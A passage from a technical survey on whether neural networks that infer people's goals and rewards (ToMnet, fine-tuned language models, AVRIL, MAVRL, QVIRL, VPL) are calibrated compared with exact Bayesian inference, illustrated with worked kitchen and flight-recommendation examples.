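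More recent results are mixed but better overall. *BayesFlow*-type networks and related methods can now be well calibrated on moderately large problems. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) reports roughly flat rank histograms for all 16 parameters of a model of paired stars. In the study closest to goal inference, *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained one network to infer parameters such as a person's level of caution from choices and response times, across many models of human decision-making. Its calibration error was 0.021 on 1,000 randomly chosen model configurations with 200 simulated datasets each. Networks trained for a single configuration did slightly better on two of the three model families (0.017 against 0.023, and 0.013 against 0.020) and about the same on the third.

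Some networks are still overconfident, though. In *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026), a correction after training only partly fixed the overconfidence of a network that infers cosmological parameters from bent starlight. Calibration also depends heavily on staying within the training range. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026), nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 87.5% of the time on tasks like those in training, but only 57% of the time when the datasets were larger and 74% when there were more unknowns. Huang and colleagues likewise found their network miscalibrated on a family of decision models it hadn't been trained on, until they trained it further. A good calibration figure therefore applies to a network on a particular population of simulated people, and is little evidence of how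 well calibrated the same network is elsewhere.

### Why a calibrated network can still mislead

Consider a network that ignores what people do and always returns the prior. In the kitchen, it gives each goal one third, and across all simulated people one third do want tea. It is perfectly calibrated, its coverage is right at every level, and it is useless. Hermans and colleagues point this out themselves, and recommend reporting how much the posterior gains over the prior as well. Falkiewicz and colleagues write the combined aim as an optimization problem, to find the posterior with the best average log score among those with correct coverage. (They also train networks for coverage directly.)

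Rank tests have the same weakness if they rank only the parameters. Modrák and colleagues fixed this by also ranking the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed behaviour under a given goal. For the cupboard walk, this probability is 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the goal. The true goal has an average likelihood of 0.46 among people who make the walk. Goals drawn from the prior average only 0.33, so they explain the walk less well than the true goals, and the ranks pile up at one end. Goals drawn from the kitchen network's output average 0.57, so they explain the walk too well. The test therefore shows that both networks are wrong and distinguishes between them. Its drawback in goal inference is that computing each likelihood requires planning, although a designer only has to do this during testing.

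A less obvious failure can occur even when the network responds to behaviour, or when its output is more informative than the prior. Suppose half of all walks warrant a probability of 0.60 for tea, and the other half warrant 1.00 because the person is already holding the tea tin. A network that outputs 0.80 for every walk is right 80% of the time, and its reliability diagram has one point, exactly on the diagonal, but its probability is wrong for every person. When the walk is ambiguous, its output implies a 0.20 chance that a teabag would be a mistake. The real chance is 0.40, so an assistant may go ahead when it should ask. When the person is holding the tin, the output still implies a 0.20 chance of a mistake although the real chance is zero, so the assistant may ask a question with an obvious answer.

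The log score does differ between the network and the exact posterior. When only tea is distinguished from everything else, the network averages 0.50 nats and the exact posterior 0.34. But one can't tell from the network's score alone that 0.34 was possible.

A network is calibrated on average if its probabilities match frequencies over everyone it observes, and conditionally calibrated if they match among people who behaved in the same way. Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2024) note in *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* that correct expected coverage is necessary but not sufficient for conditional calibration. The assistant needs conditional calibration because it has to act on what one particular person did.

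A test that checks calibration within groups should group people by their observed behaviour, not by their true reward. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that even exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only when averaged over the prior, not for each parameter value. Suppose people's liking for sugar follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an assistant sees one observation of each person's liking, with noise of the same size. The exact 90% interval contains the true value for 90% of people overall, but for 98% of those whose value is 0 and only 63% of those whose value is 2, because the prior pulls estimates towards the average. A designer who tested only on people with a very sweet tooth would therefore reject exact inference as overconfident.

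### Testing one observation at a time

The direct way to test conditional calibration is to keep only the simulated people who behaved like the person of interest. This works when there are only a few possible actions, but it soon requires many simulations. If one simulated person in a thousand makes the walk to the cupboard, collecting 100 of them takes about 100,000 simulations. With continuous behaviour, such as an exact path across the kitchen, no two simulated people match exactly.

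*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) focuses the rank test on one observation. In the kitchen, the designer would draw a reward from the network's posterior for the observed walk, simulate what a person with that reward might do next, and have the network infer the reward again from the walk and the new steps together. If both posteriors follow Bayes' rule, the drawn reward's rank among samples from the updated posterior is uniformly distributed. The test takes only seconds with an amortized network. A biased network could in principle pass if its bias were perfectly consistent. Säilynoja and colleagues consider this very unlikely, but they still call the test necessary rather than sufficient.

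Säilynoja and colleagues trained networks for two models of human decisions that combine people's choices and response times with brain recordings. Both networks passed the ordinary rank test. When they conditioned the test on two real datasets, one network had minor problems on one of them. The other was badly miscalibrated on both datasets for one parameter, the average time a person takes to encode what they see. The ordinary test can miss such a failure because it affects only a small region of the possible data, or because errors in the opposite direction elsewhere cancel it out.

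*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) proposes a similar test with an adjustable neighbourhood around the observation. A failure in the narrowest neighbourhood counts even if the network passes in a wider one, because a large well-calibrated region can hide a small badly calibrated one. In *L-C2ST*, Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023) instead train a classifier to distinguish true parameters from the network's samples, given the observation. If the classifier does better than chance at a particular observation, the network's posterior is wrong there. Neither test requires samples from the exact posterior.

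If one can compute the exact posterior, or approximate it with a long sampling run, comparing the stated uncertainty directly with it is still the best test. This would immediately expose the constant 0.80. Dubey and colleagues made such a comparison, as did Hülskamp and colleagues, who found uneven errors that a check of only a few randomly chosen cases could miss. The sampling run can also be biased, and Säilynoja and colleagues note that the standard convergence checks sometimes miss this.

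The choice of distance measure also matters, because some measures don't show whether an approximation is too narrow or too wide. Hermans and colleagues constructed one of each for the same posterior. A classifier could distinguish both from the exact posterior equally well, with a score of 0.7 where 0.5 means indistinguishable, but only the narrow one would lead an assistant to act too soon. Also reporting the entropies of the approximation and the exact posterior shows the direction of the error.

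### Real people don't come with labels

All of these tests require a known goal or reward, which is seldom recorded for real people. For instance, Huang and Radev (2025), in *Modeling Multi-Agent Motion Dynamics in Immersive Rooms*, want to infer from people's paths through a virtual-reality room how strongly each person is drawn to objects and how much they follow others. They tested their method on simulated walkers, whose true parameters they had set themselves. These parameters can't be measured directly in real visitors.

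One substitute is to predict what people do next. Huang, Schumacher and colleagues applied their network to 72 people judging whether statements were true, 149 naming the ink colours of words, and 12 judging orientations. They then simulated new responses from the inferred parameters. The simulated response times were off by an average of 110, 15 and 34 milliseconds, respectively, and the overall patterns matched well. But a mismatch could come from the network or from the decision model, and a match doesn't prove that the posterior is right. For example, if everyone in the kitchen who wants tea or coffee fills the kettle, the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.90 that the kettle gets filled, and the network gives 0.98. The network is then off by only 0.08 about the kettle, although it is off by 0.30 about tea.

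One can also wait and see what the person makes. This gives a label for goals, though not for reward weights, and the label can be wrong. Someone who wanted tea may find the tin empty and settle for coffee. If that happens to one tea drinker in ten, only 54 of the 100 people end up with tea, and a network that correctly gave 0.60 looks overconfident. The assistant's help can distort the label in the other direction. Suppose it hands tea to everyone who makes the walk, and half of the 40 people who wanted something else drink it out of politeness. Then 80 of the 100 end up with tea, and the kitchen network's calibration error appears to be 0.10 instead of 0.30. The test therefore needs episodes in which the assistant only watches.

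Asking people beforehand avoids this problem, but saying "tea" aloud may make someone stick to tea when they would otherwise have changed their mind. An experimenter can also assign the goals, which removes doubt about the labels. But the experimenter then also chooses how often each goal occurs, and people told to fetch soup may not walk to the cupboard the way hungry people do.

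## How close do theory-of-mind networks come to exact inference?

Labels are not a problem when the agents being observed are programs, because the programmers know each one's goal. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to watch artificial agents move around a small grid and predict what they would do next. In one of their experiments, the exact Bayesian answer is a one-line formula, so we can compare the network with it directly.

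### How ToMnet works

ToMnet has three parts. The character net takes an agent's past episodes, each a sequence of positions and moves in a grid, turns each episode into a short list of numbers, and adds the lists together. The sum, called the character embedding, represents the agent's lasting traits, such as which objects it likes. The mental-state net takes the character embedding and the agent's moves so far in the current episode, and produces a second embedding that represents the agent's current mental state. The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current grid, and outputs probabilities for the agent's next move, the objects it will consume by the end of the episode, and the squares it will visit.

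Adding the lists instead of averaging them preserves the number of episodes. An agent that went left in its only episode and an agent that went left in all five of its episodes would have the same average, but the second record justifies more confidence about the next move.

ToMnet contains no planner and no list of goals. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted the network to learn from examples how agents behave, so that designers would not have to specify a rule such as Boltzmann rationality.

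### The one exact comparison

The agents in this experiment had no goals. Each took five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities, wherever it was. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, with a parameter α. At α = 0.01, nearly every agent has one action that it almost always takes. At α = 3, most agents mix all five. Agents drawn with the same α form a "species".

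For each species, Rabinowitz and colleagues sampled 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet. The network received 0 to 10 past moves of an agent, each from a different grid, and predicted the agent's first move in a new grid. They left out the mental-state net and replaced the sum with a recurrent network that processes the moves in order.

To find the exact answer, write π for an agent's five action probabilities and n for the number of times it took each action in N observed moves. The prior density is proportional to the product of π^(α − 1) over the five actions, and the likelihood is the product of π^n. Multiplying them gives

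posterior density ∝ product over actions of π^(α + n − 1)

This is another Dirichlet distribution, with α + n in place of α. The probability that the next move is a given action is the mean of its π, which for a Dirichlet distribution is that action's parameter divided by the sum of all five:

P(next move is this action | observed moves) = (α + n) ÷ (5α + N)

The prior therefore acts like α imaginary earlier sightings of each action.

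| Observed moves | Exact probability of left next, α = 0.01 | Exact probability of left next, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One, to the left | 0.962 | 0.25 |
| Five, all to the left | 0.992 | 0.40 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted ToMnet's probabilities after one and after five identical moves alongside the exact curve, over a range of α. They concluded that the network had learned to approximate Bayes-optimal inference, but they show the match only in a graph and give no number for the remaining difference.

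They also say that the match is unsurprising. The general reason, given in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, is that a Bayesian predictor adapts fastest, on average, to tasks from the training distribution, so training a network to predict well after few observations pushes it towards Bayesian prediction. The problem was also among the easiest of its kind. The exact answer depends only on five counts, and a softmax over five actions can represent it, so the output has no approximation gap.

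When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested a network on a species it hadn't trained on, its predictions got worse. Exact inference with the wrong α gets worse too, and the formula shows by how much. These are the average KL divergences, in nats, between an agent's true action probabilities and the exact prediction after one observed move:

| Agents observed | Prediction assumes α = 0.01 | Prediction assumes α = 3 |
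|---|---|---|
| Species with α = 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| Species with α = 3 | 2.02 | 0.12 |

Prediction loss is higher when a model mistakes erratic agents for predictable ones than when it makes the reverse mistake. Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted this loss for exact inference alongside ToMnet's results, and interpreted the pattern as a sign that the network had learned the prior for the species of agents it was trained on. If so, most of the loss on unfamiliar agents comes from a misspecified prior rather than an inference gap.

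Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a single ToMnet on both species together. Either species makes any given first move with probability 0.2, so the first move gives no evidence about the agent's species. If the two species are equally common, the exact probability that the agent repeats that move is therefore the average of 0.962 and 0.25, or 0.61. If the second move differs from the first, the probability that the agent belongs to the predictable species falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and if the moves match, it rises to 0.79. The researchers found that ToMnet learned to account for two kinds of agent and adjusted its predictions accordingly.

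In all these tests, the network matched a prediction about the next action, which contains less information than a posterior over agents. The first row of the table of exact probabilities shows the difference. Before any observation, both columns give every action a probability of 0.20. With α = 0.01, this means the agent has a strong habit but the observer doesn't know which one, while with α = 3 it means the agent is erratic. The observer would learn a lot from one more observation in the first case and little in the second. An assistant deciding whether to wait, watch or ask needs to know which case it is in, and the five action probabilities don't contain that information.

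### Agents with goals

Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave the agents goals. Each 11 × 11 grid contained random walls and four objects, and consuming any object ended the episode. For each agent, one object carried almost all the reward. Agents received a small penalty for each move and planned optimally.

ToMnet's predictions improved with evidence. In one version, the network was given only one move from each of up to ten past episodes, and the average probability it assigned to the agent's true next action rose with the number of moves. Its predictions were better than chance even with no past moves, because all such agents share some behaviour, such as leaving corners.

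In another version, which resembles a real inference problem, 20% of the agents were penalized so heavily for moving that they generally went for the closest object. Given an example of an agent making a long detour to an object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek that object again from any position. If the agent had instead taken the closest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby one again.

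Bayes' rule gives a rough benchmark, which Rabinowitz and colleagues did not compute. Suppose the fifth of agents with a high movement penalty always take the closest object, and the rest always take their favourite, which is the closest a quarter of the time. An agent that took the closest object then has a high penalty with probability 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5. In a new grid where that object is far away, a calibrated observer would predict that the agent is equally likely to take it or the closest object. The published maps show only the object to which ToMnet gave the highest probability from each square, so they don't show whether it gave the two objects equal probability.

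None of ToMnet's outputs is a distribution over goals. Its object predictions are four separate yes-or-no probabilities that the agent will consume each object, and they need not sum to one. An agent may also consume an object it does not prefer. In one grid, the agent started in a closed chamber with a blue object. ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would take it whatever its preference, since that was the quickest way to stop incurring a penalty for each move. An assistant that treated this prediction as the agent's goal would wrongly conclude that any agent in the chamber prefers blue objects.

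The character embedding is a single point, so it isn't a posterior either. Agents with different favourite objects form separate clusters, but a point can't represent uncertainty. In a later experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced the point with a normal distribution in each of eight dimensions and penalized departures from a standard normal prior, a technique called a variational bottleneck. The new embedding behaved like a posterior in one important respect. For agents that couldn't see the grid, and so couldn't show any preference, the dimensions that encoded the favourite object stayed at the prior.

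The widths of these curves are harder to trust. The penalty is the KL term from the ELBO, but Rabinowitz and colleagues raised its weight only to 0.01, while the ELBO gives it a weight of 1. For a fixed prediction net and an unrestricted family of curves, the best output under a weight w is the prior times the likelihood raised to the power 1/w. With w at 0.01, each piece of evidence counts as if it had been observed a hundred times. Weighting the evidence this way in the kitchen walk would give tea a probability of almost 1. Learning the prediction net along with the curves can compensate for some of this overcounting, but nothing in ToMnet's training makes the widths match the real uncertainty about an agent.

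ToMnet also made an error in the experiments on false beliefs. The agents had to visit a marked square before collecting their favourite object, and when they reached it, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agents could see only two squares in each direction, so a more distant swap could not affect their next move. ToMnet, which saw the whole grid, largely learned this even when its training included no swaps. But it still predicted that swaps out of the agents' sight would have some effect on the next move. Ideal inference would have predicted none, because all the agents in that experiment had the same field of view.

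"Machine Theory of Mind" reports likelihoods, divergences and log losses, but no reliability diagram, calibration error or coverage test, even in its appendices. For agents that were neural networks, ToMnet's log loss on the next move was 0.73 nats with both embeddings and 1.12 with neither, where uniform guessing scores 1.61. The 0.73 was for new agents and the loss on training agents was almost the same (0.72), so overfitting wasn't a problem. When Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet another agent's character embedding, the loss rose to 1.69, worse than guessing. Its predictions evidently rely on what it has inferred about an agent's character. These numbers can't show whether they rely on it too much, since nobody knows how far below 0.73 the loss would be with exact inference.

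### Worse when it matters most

Mann (2021), in *Neural Bayesian goal inference for symbolic planning domains*, had the network predict the goal itself and compared it with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a Bayesian algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built to avoid planning for every goal in advance. SIPS keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. With every new observation, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the observation, and replaces those that don't. It can also bring back a goal that it discarded too early.

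When the training cases resembled the test cases, the networks were less accurate than SIPS early in each sequence of observations but about as accurate later on. They were also far faster once the training time was spread over many uses. Their accuracy was lower when the test cases differed more from the training cases.

The early steps matter most for an assistant. After the first step or two, several goals are still plausible, and the assistant has to choose between acting, watching and asking. By the time someone is holding the tea tin, almost any method will identify the right goal, and there is little left to ask.

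Mann's result concerns accuracy, not calibration. But the comparison rules out exaggerated confidence as the only cause of the early errors, because a network that only exaggerated, like the one in the kitchen, would still rank the goals correctly and lose no accuracy. SIPS is itself an approximation based on a limited number of samples, so even its early advantage does not directly measure the inference gap.

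### Language models that imitate a Bayesian

Language models may have the same ability, because their training also uses the log penalty, applied to the next word. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) describes this training as amortized Bayesian prediction, but adds that real language models only partly pass tests of Bayesian consistency. One test requires the current probability of an outcome to equal the average of its possible probabilities after the next observation, weighted by their likelihood. The Dirichlet formula passes this test. With α = 3 and one move to the left, the probability of left is 0.25. After the next move, it will be 0.294 with probability 0.25 or 0.235 with probability 0.75, which averages to 0.25. Language models can also change their predictions when the same examples are reordered, which the Dirichlet formula never does.

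*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests preference inference in a setting where the exact posterior can be computed. A simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's reward has one weight for each feature, taken from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Excluding the user whose weights are all zero leaves 624 possible users. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends a flight and then learns which one the user wanted. An exact Bayesian assistant starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users, eliminates those who would have chosen differently after each round, and recommends the best flight under the average of the remaining users' rewards.

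Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned small language models in two ways, on the flights that users really chose and on the flights that the Bayesian assistant recommended, mistakes included. They measured accuracy on new sets of flights, where guessing scores 33%:

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 37% |
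| Gemma 2 9B, trained on users' choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian assistant's picks | 57% | 76% |

Two other small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reached 75% and 68% after training on the Bayesian assistant's picks. All three small models then agreed with that assistant about 80% of the time. Without such training, the best model in the study, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%, and human participants went from 39% to 47%. These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so their scores without this training don't show what current models can do.

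The skill carried over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, the fine-tuned Gemma scored 66%, up from 37%. On shopping for real products, where nobody can write down the exact posterior, it scored 73%, up from 54%, while a model trained directly on shopping scored 84%. With 500 human users, all assistants did worse, but the fine-tuned models did better than the exact one. The exact assistant's model of the user is misspecified for real people, so one careless choice can make it eliminate the right reward.

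Training a language model on a Bayesian teacher's picks makes it more accurate than training it on users' own choices, but in principle it should make the model's calibration worse. In the kitchen walk, the teacher would pick tea every time, so the log penalty would push the model towards a probability of 1 for tea. With enough data, the users' own choices would instead lead it to the exact posterior. The teacher's picks contain no probabilities, and a model that imitated them perfectly would show no doubt in its choices, although Qiu and colleagues suggest that such picks teach a model to maintain uncertainty.

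Qiu and colleagues also tested whether a model's explicit ratings of the user's preferences match its recommendations. They prompted the model to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then applied the Bayesian assistant's decision rule to the probabilities it assigned to the five ratings. For the fine-tuned Gemma, the resulting choices were right 72% of the time, close to the 76% for its direct recommendations. For the fine-tuned Qwen, they were right only 36% of the time, barely above guessing, although its direct recommendations were right 68% of the time. An assistant built on Qwen that used these ratings to decide when to ask a question would be relying on ratings that don't reflect how it makes recommendations.

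The opposite failure also occurred. When Qiu and colleagues described the exact posterior in words to the original Gemma, it didn't use that information, and its direct recommendations stayed at 38%.

### Do the choices follow from the beliefs?

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) examines the same fine-tuned models to find where they fall short of exact inference. In the fifth round, the Gemma trained on Bayesian picks made the same recommendation as the exact assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the Gemma trained on users' choices. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model. Each model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its choice probabilities, was also compared with the exact assistant's. The correlation was 0.61 for the model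 trained on Bayesian picks and 0.30 for the one trained on users' choices.

Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs with linear probes, simple functions trained to read a probability distribution over each preference from a model's internal activity. For beliefs before the last round, the average divergence from the exact posterior was 0.25 for the model trained on Bayesian picks and 0.40 for the other model. A uniform guess would give a divergence between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. This is close to a direct measure of an inference gap for preferences, though part of the divergence may be due to the probes.

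They then tested whether the models use these beliefs. They overwrote part of each model's internal activity with the typical pattern for a given preference, such as a strong preference for short flights. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the exact assistant's would change and stayed the same when it wouldn't. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.50. The model trained on Bayesian picks scored 0.77, and the other scored 0.52.

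Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed the decoded beliefs into the exact assistant's decision rule. Agreement with the exact assistant rose by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, for the model trained on Bayesian picks, but by 9 points, to 78%, for the other model. The first model's decisions are therefore already close to the best its beliefs allow, and most of its remaining error comes from the beliefs themselves. Llama gave similar results. In Qwen, overwriting the beliefs had almost no effect, and the exact rule raised agreement by 6 or 7 points for both versions, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

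Tsvilodub and colleagues also call the fine-tuned models more decisive than the exact assistant, because the model trained on Bayesian picks gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the assistant. This comparison is misleading as a measure of confidence about the user, because the 0.46 comes from applying the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1, to the flights' expected values, whereas the simulated users always take their best flight. The exact assistant's pick is right 81% of the time, and because its prior and likelihood are correct here, its posterior must also give that pick an average probability of 0.81.

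By that standard, 0.74 isn't too high, and it is close to the 76% accuracy that Qiu and colleagues measured after the same training. The model trained on users' choices assigned its pick a probability of 0.72 but was right only 61% of the time. That looks overconfident, even though users' choices are the training signal that should produce calibrated probabilities given enough data. This is only a rough check, because the probabilities and accuracies come from different sets of flights, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

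The decoded beliefs show a clearer sign of overconfidence. When Tsvilodub and colleagues made one or three of the user's choices random, the beliefs they decoded from both models were more concentrated than the exact assistant's. For the model trained on Bayesian picks, the divergence was 0.52 with one random choice and 0.58 with three. Flattening the beliefs, by raising each probability to the power 0.2 and rescaling, reduced these figures to 0.083 and 0.059. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that the probes are partly responsible, because they trained the probes only on users who never chose at random.

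## Do learned reward models know what they do not know about a person?

The flight assistants had to distinguish only 624 possible users, so an exact posterior was easy to compute. A household assistant has to infer how much a person values every situation its actions could lead to. A network that represents these values is called a reward model. Most reward models output a single number for each situation. A few output a distribution, which is supposed to be wider where there is little evidence about the person.

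### Two meanings of "amortized"

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL). Its encoder takes a state, such as a mug of tea on the table, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the reward for that state. The person's behaviour is used to train the encoder but isn't an input to it, so each new person requires a new network. The encoder is amortized only in the sense that one network covers all states.

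*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents variational preference learning (VPL), which is amortized across people. Its encoder takes one user's answers to a few questions and outputs a distribution over that user's preferences in a single pass. Earlier sections used "amortized" in this sense, and only this kind of network could respond to a new visitor within a second or two.

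### How AVRIL and its successor learn rewards

AVRIL avoids repeated planning by training a second network alongside the encoder. This network estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, extended the method from demonstrations to four types of feedback, adding comparisons between two stretches of behaviour, ratings, and interventions that stop the agent. Training maximizes

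sum over feedback types of average log P(feedback | rewards, Q)
− λ_KL × KL(encoder's distribution, prior)
+ λ_TD × average log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

The first line measures how well the model explains the feedback. For a comparison, the model applies the Boltzmann formula to the total rewards of the two stretches. For a rating, the probability depends on where the total reward falls between learned cutpoints. For a demonstration, the model applies the Boltzmann formula to the Q-values of the available actions. For a stop, the chance of an intervention grows as the agent's poor choices accumulate. Because each type of feedback has its own likelihood, nobody has to choose how much a rating should count relative to a demonstration.

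The second line keeps the rewards close to the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. When λ_KL is 1, the first two lines have the form of an ELBO.

The third line links the two networks. Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Subtracting the discounted value of the next step from the value of this one leaves the reward for this step alone, and the term is high when the encoder assigns that reward a high probability. Without this link, the demonstrations would not train the encoder, because their likelihood contains only Q-values.

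AVRIL is the version that uses only demonstrations and sets λ_KL to 1. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies AVRIL to language models.

### Good returns with any width

Baur and colleagues compared MAVRL with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the kind of slow sampling that Ramachandran and Amir used. On three small grid worlds, MCMC took about 155 seconds and MAVRL took between 4.5 and 4.9. Policies trained on the rewards MAVRL inferred had comparable or better returns, measured by the true reward they collected.

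The return provides little information about the quality of the uncertainty estimates. If the policy is planned from the mean rewards, multiplying every standard deviation by ten would leave the policy and its return unchanged. Baur and colleagues also report a distance between the inferred and true reward functions, but it compares single functions, so it doesn't measure the width of the inferred distribution either. They report no coverage test or calibration error, even in the appendices, although their MCMC samples could have served as a reference for the width. They chose the weights λ_KL and λ_TD, which directly affect the width, by searching between 0.001 and 2 for the best return.

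They do show maps of the inferred variance, which look sensible. After two demonstrations, the variance is low along the demonstrated paths, and large areas elsewhere remain undetermined. Comparisons cover more of the grid but can overrate states that the agent often passes through. Ratings identify the goal reliably but provide little information about its surroundings. A model trained on all the feedback combines these strengths. But the variance can follow the right pattern and still be too low everywhere.

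In another test using simulated feedback, Baur and colleagues corrupted one type of feedback at a time without changing the model's assumption that it was reliable. With corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, the model trained on all four types kept at least 90% of its return. With corrupted demonstrations, it kept 38% on one grid, 50% on another and 77% on the third.

The corrupted demonstrations came from an almost random agent with β = 0.1, but the model assumed β = 10. Suppose the agent picks one of two actions, and we know that one is better by 1 unit of value but not which. The model treats the choice as 22,000 to 1 evidence that the chosen action is better, when under the true β it is only about 1.1 to 1. Exact inference with the same assumed β would make the same mistake, so much of the loss is probably due to misspecification. Without MCMC runs on the corrupted feedback, we can't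 tell how much the approximation added.

### A coverage test for AVRIL

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test of AVRIL. They generated 100 random 8 × 8 grids, simulated five short demonstrations in each, and drew 5,000 samples from the posterior with an MCMC method. They also tested their own method, QVIRL, which learns a distribution over Q-values, including the correlations between them, and derives the rewards from that distribution.

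| Method | True rewards inside 90% intervals | Demonstrator's action probabilities inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| MCMC | 89% | 91% |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, even though Bajgar and colleagues had helped it by choosing the weight λ (MAVRL's λ_TD) that brought it closest to the MCMC samples on ten other grids. Its mean rewards were also too close to the prior, and a policy planned from them did worse than random actions.

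The objective itself explains much of the trouble with the width. AVRIL learns only a single estimate of each Q-value, so the third line asks the encoder to put its probability on one number, as if the person's reward were known. The second line pulls the variance back towards 1. If the reward implied by the Q-values is zero, the variance that balances the two is

best variance = 1 − λ

With λ at 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71. Both terms enter the objective once per demonstrated step, so their balance is the same whether the person was seen in that state once or a thousand times. The variance is larger when the implied reward is further from zero, but extra demonstrations still affect the variance only by changing the Q-values. When λ exceeds 1, the objective keeps improving as the variance shrinks to zero.

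Bajgar and colleagues saw this sensitivity in a 3 × 3 grid. With λ at 0.1, AVRIL's posterior was essentially the prior. At 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where MCMC gave values between 40 and 64. At 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. The standard deviation collapsed at a lower λ than in the simplified calculation, but the pattern is the same.

Chan and van der Schaar had earlier shown, on a toy grid, that AVRIL's standard deviation was high in states the demonstrator had rarely visited. They took this as a sign that it captured what the demonstrations left unknown. But a network that gave one fixed variance to visited states and the prior's variance to all others would produce a similar pattern. Their other tests, on intensive-care records and simulated control tasks, measured how well AVRIL matched doctors' decisions and how much reward its policies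 earned.

MAVRL has the same problem with demonstrations and stops, which reach the encoder through the Q-values. Comparisons and ratings act on rewards sampled from the encoder, so the amount of that evidence can affect the width. Nobody has measured MAVRL's coverage, and AVRIL's 52% is not an estimate of it.

### Why independent Gaussians are too narrow

Even with a perfect objective, AVRIL and MAVRL would still be limited because they give each state's reward an independent Gaussian, while feedback usually ties rewards together. Poddar and colleagues point out that a comparison between two options gives information only about the difference between their rewards.

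Suppose someone has often chosen between tea and coffee, so the assistant knows fairly well how much more they like one than the other, but not how much they care about having a hot drink at all. If tea is worth a lot to them, so is coffee. With one reward on each axis, the exact posterior is a narrow diagonal ridge. Let each reward have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them be 0.9.

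Under ELBO training, the best independent Gaussian for tea has the variance that tea's reward would have if coffee's were already known:

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

Its standard deviation is 0.44 times the true one, and its 90% interval contains the true reward only 53% of the time. (The similarity to AVRIL's 52% is a coincidence.) Its divergence from the exact posterior is −½ log 0.19, or 0.83 nats. All of this divergence is approximation gap, so a better encoder can't remove it.

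| Quantity | Exact standard deviation | Best independent Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for tea | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Tea minus coffee | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Average of tea and coffee | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The assistant would be slightly too unsure when choosing between tea and coffee, but far too sure when deciding whether to make a hot drink or leave the person alone. The second decision depends on the average, which the comparisons gave no information about.

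Ratings of long stretches can be worse. Suppose each step's reward has a prior variance of 1, and a rating measures the total reward of ten steps with a noise variance of 0.1. The rating almost fixes the total but gives little information about any single step, so the exact standard deviation for each step is still 0.95. The best approximation with independent Gaussians gives 0.30. Real ratings are coarser, which makes the effect smaller, but MAVRL did learn from ratings and comparisons of ten-step stretches on the grids.

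Training on KL(exact, network) would restore the correct width for each reward, but it would lose information about how the rewards compare, and the standard deviation of tea minus coffee would rise to 1.41. Only a model that includes correlations between the rewards can get all three rows right. Bajgar and colleagues give the same reason for modelling correlations in QVIRL: demonstrations stay equally likely if all the Q-values in a state shift by the same amount. QVIRL must still be retrained for each new set of demonstrations, and the team checked its coverage only on small grids, where MCMC was feasible.

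### A posterior over the user

VPL describes each user by a short list of numbers, z, called the user variable. An encoder processes each of the user's comparisons separately, combines the results with an attention layer, and outputs a Gaussian over z. A decoder takes z and a possible outcome and returns that user's reward for it. Poddar and colleagues trained both networks together on an evidence lower bound (ELBO), so that z would help predict the user's choices while the Gaussian stayed close to a prior.

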